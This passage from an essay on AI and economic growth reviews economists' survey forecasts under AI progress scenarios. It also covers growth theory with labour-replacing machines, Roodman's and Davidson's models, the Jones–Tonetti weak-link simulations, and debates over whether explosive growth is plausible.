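| Economists | 14.0% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

In the paper's abstract, Karger and colleagues write that experts forecast growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario. "Experts" probably covers both economists and AI experts, whose pooled median is 4.0%. The median for economists alone is 3.5%, so quoting 4% as the economists' view overstates what they expected, though by much less than they disagreed with each other.

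An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make a noticeable difference over a generation, and the economists' rapid forecast is a full point above their unconditional one. Karger and colleagues calculate that American output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. They thought very capable AI could change the economy a great deal while growth stayed within the range that Americans have already experienced.

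### How little the AI scenarios matter to the forecasts

Growth in 2025–2029 is uncertain partly because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. It is also uncertain for many other reasons, which would remain even if everyone knew the AI scenario. A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates the two. Let g be the growth rate and S the AI scenario. Then

Var(g) = E[Var(g|S)] + Var(E[g|S])

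Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The first term on the right is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. In the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, Karger and colleagues found that 94.9% of the variance lay within scenarios and 5.1% between them. For 2045–2049, the share between scenarios was 5.3%.

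These figures compare the rapid scenario with the slow and moderate ones combined, because respondents gave full probability ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast. A rough calculation from the medians gives the same answer. Weighted by their probabilities, the slow and moderate scenarios have average growth of about 2.33%, which is 0.97 points below the rapid scenario's 3.3%. With probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, the variance between the two groups is

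0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² ≈ 0.11

The standard deviation of all the forecasts together is 1.494 points, so the total variance is about 2.23, and 0.11 is 5.1% of that. Treating slow and moderate progress as separate scenarios would raise the share only to about 8.5%.

Only 5.1% of the variance was between scenarios because the economists thought the rapid scenario unlikely and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. If they had given the same probabilities but forecast 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the share would have been about 98%. The 5.1% therefore reflects what these economists believe and isn't independent evidence that AI has little effect on growth. Karger and colleagues also capped growth rates at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. The cap is reasonable, but it prevents the pooled results from showing explosive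 growth even if some respondents expected it.

An economist's growth forecast is therefore weak evidence of what AI progress she expects. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Two economists who accepted the median growth rate for each scenario, but gave the rapid one chances of 6.7% and 20%, would forecast growth of about 2.4% and 2.5% for 2025–2029. Even an economist who ruled out rapid progress would forecast about 2.3%. Disagreements over immigration, tariffs and the next recession obscure differences this small.

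In this survey, economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely tended to forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with everyone else's. In February 2026, a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the survey's respondents did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

Growth itself would also be weak evidence about which scenario had occurred. Suppose growth averages 2.5% in 2025–2029. If we treat the pooled forecasts as normal curves, with the averages and spreads the economists gave, growth close to 2.5% is about 0.63 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the other two combined. An economist who began with a 14% chance of rapid progress should lower it to about 9%. Even 5% growth would raise the chance only from 14% to about 35%.

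Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree more about how much growth a given AI scenario would bring than about which scenario will occur. Differences between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and differences that came from their views on which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. These results are evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people largely agree on the economics and disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they expect different AI.

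The finding has limits, some of which Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Two economists who imagined the rapid scenario may have pictured different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. The survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, whom Cunningham's argument has to cover. The finding is stronger evidence about disagreement among economists than about disagreement between a typical economist and someone at an AI company who expects explosive growth.

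### Whether the economists underrate rapid AI

Growth of 3.5% a year seems low for an economy in which machines surpass people at most tasks. If the economists are wrong about that figure, growth could depend on AI much more than their forecasts suggest. They explained in writing why they chose such low figures.

The economists' most common reason was delay. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganise their work around them. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast that workers would use generative AI for only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Delay is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, because by then firms would have had fifteen years or more to adapt and AI would probably have continued to improve.

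The economists also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. These may well reduce growth, but most of them would do so in the slow scenario too. They help to explain why all the forecasts are low more than why rapid AI would add only about one and a half percentage points compared with slow AI. An ageing population should even matter less if robots can do the work of the people who retire. Shortages of power, chips and data centres are more specific to AI, and could limit how much work it does, however capable it is, because new capacity takes years to build.

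According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. But no economy has had machines that surpass people at most tasks either, so the historical record is weaker evidence about the rapid scenario than about ordinary technological change. Some respondents worried that rapid AI could lower output through mass departure from the workforce, social unrest or a catastrophe, which partly explains why the bottom of their range is as low as 1%.

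Karger and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the low figures. The survey's website prominently displayed past growth rates, and people who see a number before making an estimate often stay too close to it. The 2018 survey had the same weakness. Respondents in 2026 were given detailed descriptions of advanced AI, which removes one of Davidson's objections to the earlier survey, but they still didn't have to estimate anything above the 90th percentile. The results therefore don't show whether a typical economist gives explosive growth in the rapid scenario a 5% chance or a 0.01% chance.

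AI experts expected more growth, with a median of 5.3%, but they disagreed widely. A quarter of them had a best guess of 10% or more for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. Across all groups, the respondents who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. AI experts may know more about what the technology will do, but they may also be more enthusiastic about it than the evidence justifies. Superforecasters have no professional interest in AI, and their median of 4.0% was close to that of the economists. However, they earned their reputation in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where they could learn from their mistakes within a few years, so their record only weakly supports their forecasts for the 2040s.

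The economists also expected faster productivity growth than the headline growth rate suggests. In the rapid scenario, they expected output per worker to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, about twice the recent rate, and TFP to grow by 2.5% a year, about two and a half times the recent rate. Total output would grow more slowly than output per worker because fewer people would be working. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, but its population was also growing faster than it is now. Growth per person in the rapid scenario could therefore exceed that of the post-war boom.

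Many respondents also seem to have imagined a less extreme scenario than the one they read. When their explanations departed from its wording, they most often assumed that AI would advance faster at mental work than robots would at physical work. In that economy, software might design a new factory in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it. Growth of 3.5% is much easier to defend for that economy than for one where machines can do both.

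## What growth theory predicts with and without AI that replaces labour

In an economy where software designs factories but people build them, the supply of people still limits output. If machines could do both jobs, it wouldn't. Growth theory needs only two equations to show how much difference this makes. The first describes production:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, whose growth rate is TFP growth. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra workers to use the new machines.

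The second equation describes how technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × L^λ

The left-hand side is how much technology improves per year. L now stands for researchers, whom most of these models treat as a fixed share of the workforce. δ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The most important number is φ, which describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help, as when chemists use computers, or they can leave only the harder ideas to find. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

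### Why growth slows without AI

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / (1−φ)

Steady technological progress requires steady growth in the number of researchers. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model, and Charles Jones published the best-known version in 1995. Income per person grows somewhat faster than technology, at g/(1−α), because better technology also leads people to accumulate more capital.

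For φ, Davidson relies on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it at −2.1 from American data, taking λ as 1. With α at one third, the formula gives these long-run rates:

| Yearly growth in the number of researchers | Growth in technology | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0% | fades towards zero | fades towards zero |

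The top row is close to the US historical record. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, technology growth would fall gradually, from 1.3% to half that rate after 25 years and a quarter of it after 75.

The number of researchers grew faster than the population in the twentieth century because a rising share of workers went into research. John Fernald and Charles Jones, whose estimates Davidson cites, attributed 58% of American growth since 1950 to that rising share and another 20% to better education. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, estimates that about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. These sources must eventually run out, since no more than 100% of workers can be researchers. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and the United Nations expects population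 growth to slow sharply this century.

The population may even shrink, since women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, showed that if the world population falls as a result, standard models no longer predict exponential growth, and living standards "stagnate for a population that vanishes". Suppose technology is improving by 1.3% a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 1% a year. With φ at −2.1, technology never improves by more than about 70% in total. Income per person a little more than doubles over the following centuries and then stops rising.

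Davidson gives a probability of about 75% that semi-endogenous models correctly explain recent growth. The main alternatives produce steady growth without more researchers, but usually only if φ or a similar parameter has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates without limit if φ is just above 1 and dies away if it is just below. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked of one such model that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". A model that Pietro Peretto published in 2020 may avoid the problem, because the creation of new firms spreads research more thinly at just the rate that keeps growth steady. Davidson doubted that it succeeds, partly because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population. Even so, he left a 20 to 25% chance that income at the frontier will keep growing at a steady rate until 2100 for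 some reason that economists haven't identified.

The best-supported theory predicts slower growth without AI that can replace workers. A forecast of 2% growth in income per person until 2100 is, if anything, optimistic for an economy without such AI.

### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose that robots can do any job a person can. Robots are capital, so firms can build more of them out of output. Let robots make up a fixed fraction r of all capital, and let each unit of robot capital do the work of b people. If H is the number of human workers, total labour is

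L = H + b × r × K

H stays roughly constant while K grows, so after a while robots do nearly all the work and L is close to b × r × K. Substituting this into the production equation gives

Y ≈ A × ((1−r) × K)^α × (b × r × K)^(1−α) = c × A × K

where c combines the constants. The exponents α and 1−α add up to 1, so output is now proportional to A × K. Doubling capital doubles output, because the new capital includes the workers to run the new machines.

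If people invest a share s of output, and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, then

growth of K = s × c × A − d

Suppose that a year's output is initially worth one third of the capital stock, that people invest 25% of that output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. If technology doubles, capital grows by 11.7% a year, and if it doubles again, by 28%. By contrast, in an economy that depends on human workers, a doubling of technology makes people richer but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

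Growth therefore accelerates for as long as technology keeps improving, however slowly. If robots also do the research, technology improves faster too. Ideas still get harder to find, since φ is still −2.1, but the number of researchers now grows as fast as the capital stock. With the numbers above, and technology improving by 1.3% a year at the start, output growth takes nearly sixty years to rise from just under 5% a year to 30%. The equations predict this acceleration much more firmly than its date. If each unit of capital produces twice as much at the start, because robots are cheaper, growth reaches 30% in less than twenty years.

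### What the result depends on

The derivation assumes that machines can replace people almost completely, but growth can accelerate even if they are imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between capital and labour is below 1, a fixed number of workers limits output however many machines they have, but above 1 there is no such limit. At exactly 1, which the production equation assumes, growth can still accelerate if capital's share of income is high enough. Davidson calculates that this share would have to exceed about 75% in both production and research, compared with roughly 40% now.

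Predicted growth also depends on which kind of work the machines can do. The table gives the results of the models Davidson reviews, with φ at about −2.

| Where machines can replace people | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | No acceleration |
| Research only | A temporary rise, then growth slows again |
| Production only | Acceleration for as long as technology improves |
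| Both | Acceleration, with technology itself improving faster |

The result for research alone comes from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which people still produce all the goods, so better technology adds to capital too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research. If φ were above zero, growth would accelerate even then. Davidson points out that estimates of φ are much higher in the fields most relevant to AI (0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software) than the average for the whole economy. He also expects automated researchers to work on automating production, which would move the economy to the bottom row. That seems plausible for software but less certain for physical work, where progress depends on building and testing machines.

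Investment has to continue as well. If robot owners consumed more and invested 12.5% of output instead of 25%, technology would have to be twice as advanced to give the same growth.

Finally, the derivation leaves out inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose such an input has a 10% share of production, machines do all the work, and people still do the research. If technology makes capital 1% more productive each year, output then grows at a steady 9% a year, far above the recent rate. If machines do the research too, growth accelerates again, unless the share of the fixed input in production and research is more than about a quarter. However, that share might rise as everything else became abundant. Tasks that resist automation could limit output in a similar way.

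### The same feedback in history

Economists call an input accumulable if its stock grows when output grows. Capital has always been accumulable, and labour was too until about 1880. Higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. In these models, robots replace population growth in this loop.

Ideas make this feedback strong because any number of people can use the same one. If a country doubles its farms and its farmers, it can roughly double its harvest using the methods it already has. If it also finds methods that are twice as good, its harvest quadruples. Doubling labour, capital and technology therefore more than doubles output, so growth can accelerate when all three grow with output. Limited land weakens the effect. In Michael Kremer's model, where population follows output, growth still accelerates with φ at −2.1 if land's share of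 production is below about one third.

Kremer also found some direct evidence. Rising seas had separated Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another by about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, these regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by initial population. The chance of this happening at random is 1 in 120. But there are only five cases, and Davidson lists it as an open question whether something other than population explains the match better.

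Birth rates in richer countries fell from about 1880, a change known as the demographic transition. As a result, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. This ended the feedback from output to population, and growth at the frontier settled at around 2% a year.

Davidson tested whether growth stopped accelerating only because ideas became harder to find. He compared a φ of 0.5, which Charles Jones estimated from the last 10,000 years, with Bloom and colleagues' value of about −2. With either value, growth in the models he examined accelerates if population depends on output and not otherwise. This supports the demographic explanation, though only for someone who already accepts the models.

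### Roodman's model

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with this kind of feedback to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. This produced the forecast mentioned earlier, with a median date of 2043 for the start of explosive growth. In the fitted model, the growth rate doubles each time world output rises by a factor of about 3.5, so each such rise takes half as long as the one before. An endless series of these steps (for example, 20 years, 10, 5 and so on) adds up to a finite time, so output in the model reaches infinity, in a median year of 2047.

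Davidson does not treat infinite output as a strong objection, because physical limits would stop the process first and many useful theories fail at extremes. The record since 1900 is a bigger problem. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the actual rate of recent decades. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below its median prediction. World growth recovered from its long slowdown between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, but the economy grew only 1.7-fold in that time, whereas frontier economies have grown ten- to fifteen-fold since 1900 without accelerating. A slowdown this large probably has a cause, and the demographic transition is the obvious candidate.

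The post *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the model's median path to date TAI to about 2037, but warns readers not to rely on that date. Adding each recent decade of slow growth to the data pushes the predicted date of infinite output further into the future.

Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from the current growth rate of about 3%. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, about 40 years later than Roodman's, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Most of the delay comes from the lower starting growth rate. If the growth rate doubles each time output rises 3.5-fold, an economy growing at 7% reaches 30% growth in about twenty years, while one growing at 3% needs about 54. When Davidson also gave less weight to ancient data, the median moved to about 2090.

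Both models project the old feedback forward as though it had never stopped, so neither date is a forecast of when AI will arrive or when it might restart that feedback. Davidson suggests moving his median from 2082 to about 2110 for anyone who expects AI to have no effect on growth for another thirty years.

### Doubts about the long record

Roodman tested how much the uncertainty in the early figures matters by moving all his data points to the top and then the bottom of their plausible ranges. The median date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. Davidson found that the model still puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% when its data starts in 1300, but not when its data starts in 1600.

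These tests show that the forecast doesn't depend on the exact figures, but they don't show that the theory behind it is right. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, and fitting a model of this kind to any series with that pattern will produce acceleration. The theory is right only if growth rose gradually over thousands of years, and the poor data leave that in doubt. Davidson's analysis suggested that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but he reports that Ben Garfinkel examined the question at greater length and reached a different conclusion.

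Garfinkel proposed that growth instead changed once, in a slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Most economic historians also treat the industrial revolution as a break with the past, and Roodman's model underpredicts how quickly growth rose then. If growth changed in a single step, the long record is little evidence for the feedback between people and ideas. Another step would still be possible. Robin Hanson has used the timing of earlier steps to suggest that the next will come by 2100, with world output then doubling every two weeks or less. Davidson rightly doubts that anyone can find a reliable pattern in so few cases.

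The case for growth with AI labour doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because the derivation of Y = c × A × K uses no ancient data and no assumption about population. If Garfinkel is right, the prediction loses its historical precedent and only the equations support it.

### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Benjamin Jones found 30% growth "very unlikely". In his review of Davidson's report, he first objects to the idea that growth has already risen tenfold and could do so again. As with Cotra's comparison, the ratio depends on an uncertain starting rate. If growth began at 0.03% rather than 0.3%, it rose a hundredfold to reach 3%, and by the same reasoning it could next reach 300%. Jones thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

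Davidson accepted that this weakens the argument. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%, since until then growth had risen by only about 0.3 points. The reply shows that a lack of precedent can't settle the matter, but it benefits from hindsight, as someone in 1900 who expected another tenfold rise within a century would have been wrong.

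Jones then considers 30% annual growth, which would make income per person about 700 times higher after 25 years (he rounds this to 1,000). By comparison, Americans today have about 100 times the income a person needs to survive. Travel, for example, would have to change more than it did between the horse and the aeroplane, despite lobbying from airlines and pilots to stop it. Davidson responds that large gains need not require new infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million. Raising everybody to that level would multiply output by 100, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth.

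Jones answered that this describes poor countries catching up, which is a different problem. Many countries fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and growth models with AI don't explain how AI would fix these. Davidson thought AI could at least supply skills, since skilled migrants to poor countries earn nearly as much there as in rich ones. Jones has the stronger case, because a model in which robots replace workers assumes that firms can invest and keep the returns, and in many countries they can't.

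Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much the tasks that AI can't improve would limit income. Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson, who assumed that the improved tasks could more easily compensate for the rest, got a fourfold rise.

Jones and Davidson ended up closer than the review suggests. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that longer periods are less likely. Since a single year above 30% counts as explosive growth, some of their disagreement was about how long such growth could last.

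### How well tested the models are

Economists have little good evidence for choosing between growth models. A common objection to idea-based models is that large economies don't grow faster than small ones, although they have more researchers. Charles Jones answers that countries share their discoveries, so Belgium doesn't grow mainly through ideas that Belgians invented. The models apply to the world as a whole, which leaves economists with only one case to observe. Population growth slowed during the twentieth century while income growth stayed steady, which seems to count against semi-endogenous models, but a rising share of researchers and better education could have hidden the effect of slower population growth.

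The lack of evidence matters most for predictions about AI. No modern economy has had a labour force that grows with output, so nobody has tested these models under the conditions where they predict acceleration. Part of the prediction doesn't depend on them, because the equation for capital growth works even if technology improves at a constant rate for unknown reasons, as in the exogenous models behind most official-style forecasts to 2100. Distrusting all growth models, including the exogenous ones, removes a reason to expect explosive growth but doesn't justify ruling it out.

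Two worlds could share the same history up to today even if machines that can do all human work arrive in one of them in 2060 and never arrive in the other. Until 2060 people supply the labour in both, so the equations give the same growth for both, about 2% a year per person while the number of researchers rises quickly and less when it doesn't. A century of steady growth is good evidence about how an economy behaves when people do the work. It is also evidence that automation in that time was too limited to restart the old feedback. But both worlds would have produced the same record, so we can't use it to tell which one we live in.

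## Why capable AI might not bring explosive growth

Growth becomes explosive in those equations once machines can do all human work. But very capable AI might still leave some work to people, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of it. If output could still grow almost freely, the probability of explosive growth given transformative AI, P(G|T), would be high. Economists who think it is low mostly argue that the remaining tasks would limit how fast output could grow.

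They call these tasks weak links, because production can't do without them and they improve slowly. The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, destroyed in 1986 after its rubber seals became brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses a car as its example. Some parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but others can't, and they limit the car's speed.

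### How much unlimited AI could add

Suppose that production needs two groups of tasks. AI does an amount X of the first group, and people do an amount Z of the second. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. If σ is below 1, the tasks complement one another, and no amount of X can replace Z. The algebra is simplest when σ is one half:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

Y is output, and a and b are constants. The equation works like the total time for a trip, which is the drive to the airport plus the flight. Even if the flight were instant, the trip would still take as long as the drive.

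In a competitive market, the share of income that AI's tasks earn, s, equals X times the extra output from one more unit of X, divided by Y. The equation gives aY²/X² for that extra output, so s = aY/X. It follows that a/X = s/Y, and the other term must make up the rest, so b/Z = (1 − s)/Y. Now let AI do unlimited amounts of its tasks. The term a/X falls to zero, and output rises to a new level Y′:

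1/Y′ = b/Z = (1 − s)/Y

Y′/Y = 1/(1 − s)

In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) put software at 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% (1/0.98). Unlimited output of tasks that earn half of all income would double total output. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by 13.8, so matching that growth would take unlimited output of about 93% of all tasks by value (1 − 1/13.8).

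For any elasticity below 1, the general formula is

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The results depend heavily on σ:

| Income share of the tasks AI does without limit | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 1/2 | If σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 93% | 3.1 | 14 | 204 |
| Share needed for a 13.8-fold rise | 99.8% | 93% | 73% |

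The formula ignores capital accumulation and all other growth. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would multiply output by 1.34 in ten years, which lowers the share needed at σ = 1/2 from 93% to about 90%. People would also invest part of the extra output, and better equipment would help with the tasks AI can't do. On the other hand, the formula assumes AI can do unlimited amounts of the tasks it automates, which no real AI will. The gain also happens only once, so a doubling spread over ten years adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

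The choice of s matters as much as σ. The 2% figure for software measures current spending on it. AI that could write any program would also automate other work by writing programs to do it, so s would have to include the wages of everyone it replaced. The 2% figure shows that cheaper software would add little if people kept using it for the same things, but it can't be used to estimate the value of an unlimited supply of programmers.

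The formula helps explain why Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about the gain from unlimited AI in half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones calculated a gain of 50%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37, and Davidson's fourfold rise corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds.

The best evidence on σ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. In the March 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti note that these studies almost always find an elasticity below 1, and that one review of many estimates favours 0.3. They also use 0.3 for σ, the elasticity between tasks. The true value of σ may be lower, because part of the substitution in those studies comes from firms automating new tasks, while σ measures substitution when the set of automated tasks stays the same.

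Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have shifted so much activity towards cheap computing that its share would have grown. This is good evidence about the tasks computers have done so far. But automating new tasks pushes the share up, so AI that took over many more kinds of work could reverse the decline even if σ stayed at 0.3.

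### What Jones and Tonetti measured

Jones and Tonetti's paper is the most detailed attempt to estimate how weak links have shaped actual growth. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms automate a task once the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so productivity rises only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

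This gives a simple breakdown of TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from anything else that raises productivity everywhere. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also estimate that machines improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. With capital earning 35% of income, −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 gives about 1.2% a year, which matches the actual growth of total factor productivity (TFP).

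They then calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". In their paper, they stress that the share depends on what counts as automation. Automation contributed nothing if it means only the switch from a person to a machine, but it accounts for most of TFP growth if it includes the later improvement of machines at tasks they took over after 1950. For AI, the 87% result implies that becoming superhuman at tasks it already does well would add much less to growth than becoming adequate at tasks it can't yet do.

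In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks firms had automated the key "weak link" in their results. They had asked its Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each had been automated, decade by decade. It put the automated share for private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated lower bound on the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the upper bound on baseline growth would rise to 1.1%. The data would then be consistent with automation explaining almost none of TFP growth.

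### Their simulations of future growth

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. Ideas still get harder to find, with φ at −2, close to the value in the previous section. They simulate two futures:

- **Continuing the past:** machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have in private business.
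- **A break with the past:** machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

The second future later acquired the name "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. The March draft carries the warning "Preliminary — the numbers may change", and they have changed. Jones's slides from May contain newer results:

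| Simulation | Growth in income per person | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the past | 2.0% a year at the start, rising to 3.0% by about 2080 | 15% higher by 2060 |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 4.7% at the start, 7.3% by 2030, 13.0% by 2040 | 3.2 times as high by 2040 |

If AI continues past trends, explosive growth doesn't come this century, even though automation speeds up throughout. But in the fast simulation, income by about 2050 is 23.5 times what steady 2% growth would give, which is possible only if annual growth passes 30% during the 2040s. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Weak links therefore delay explosive growth in the fast simulation by a few decades but don't prevent it.

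The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, roughly twice the actual US rate since then. Machines outside the computer industry evidently haven't begun to improve as fast as it assumes, so 2040 in the simulation is better read as twenty years after that faster improvement begins.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In a third case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth in the slow simulation rises towards 19% a year, though it takes far longer than a century to get close. All three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so in this model an observer can't infer from decades of slow growth whether machines will ever do all human work.

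The three paths also show how sensitive the distant future is. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. For the slow simulation in the March draft, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, which gives the long-run rate:

growth = Φ × 1% / (1 − Φ) = 19%

With Φ at 0.90, the rate would be 9%, and nobody can measure Φ that precisely. The slow start is much more robust because it reflects the measured pace of automation and the low elasticity.

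### Jones's essay of 2026

Jones turns this work into a broader argument in an essay with the same title as his talk, in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and in the essay's abstract he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But he says this requires automating "the vast majority" of weak links, which takes time.

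Jones starts from the record of 2% growth, which even electricity and semiconductors didn't permanently change. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in *The Gradient*, similarly argues that earlier technologies failed to push growth past 3%, and that we should need strong evidence to move far from that baseline. Jones's interpretation of the record weakens this baseline a little. Growth might have slowed without those inventions, so they may have had large effects that the steady trend conceals. AI might likewise keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

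In a Conversable Economist post, Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, reports one of the essay's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The general formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Taylor concludes that the effect on total growth will be modest for "a decade or two, anyway". That is a fair reading of the slow simulation, but growth of 7% or 13% would not be modest.

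Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before the same AI had much effect on GDP. In that case, slow growth would not mean that AI was weak or safe.

### Will automation stay slow?

Most replies to Jones and Tonetti accept that weak links exist and question how long they would last. In their model, when capital's share of income is stable and other sources of growth are zero, income per person grows at roughly

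human improvement + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain, and weak links become less scarce. With human improvement at 0.5% and σ at 0.3, growth of 30% requires x to be about 21%. The set of tasks left to people would have to halve every three to four years. At the historical rate of 1.7%, it halves every 41 years, and at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, every 17.

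Peter McCluskey expects automation to be faster still. On his blog, Bayesian Investor, he predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks Jones's model would produce similar growth under McCluskey's assumptions. He discusses a later version of the paper, which sets σ at 0.2, making weak links more restrictive than in the March draft. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that matter for growth.

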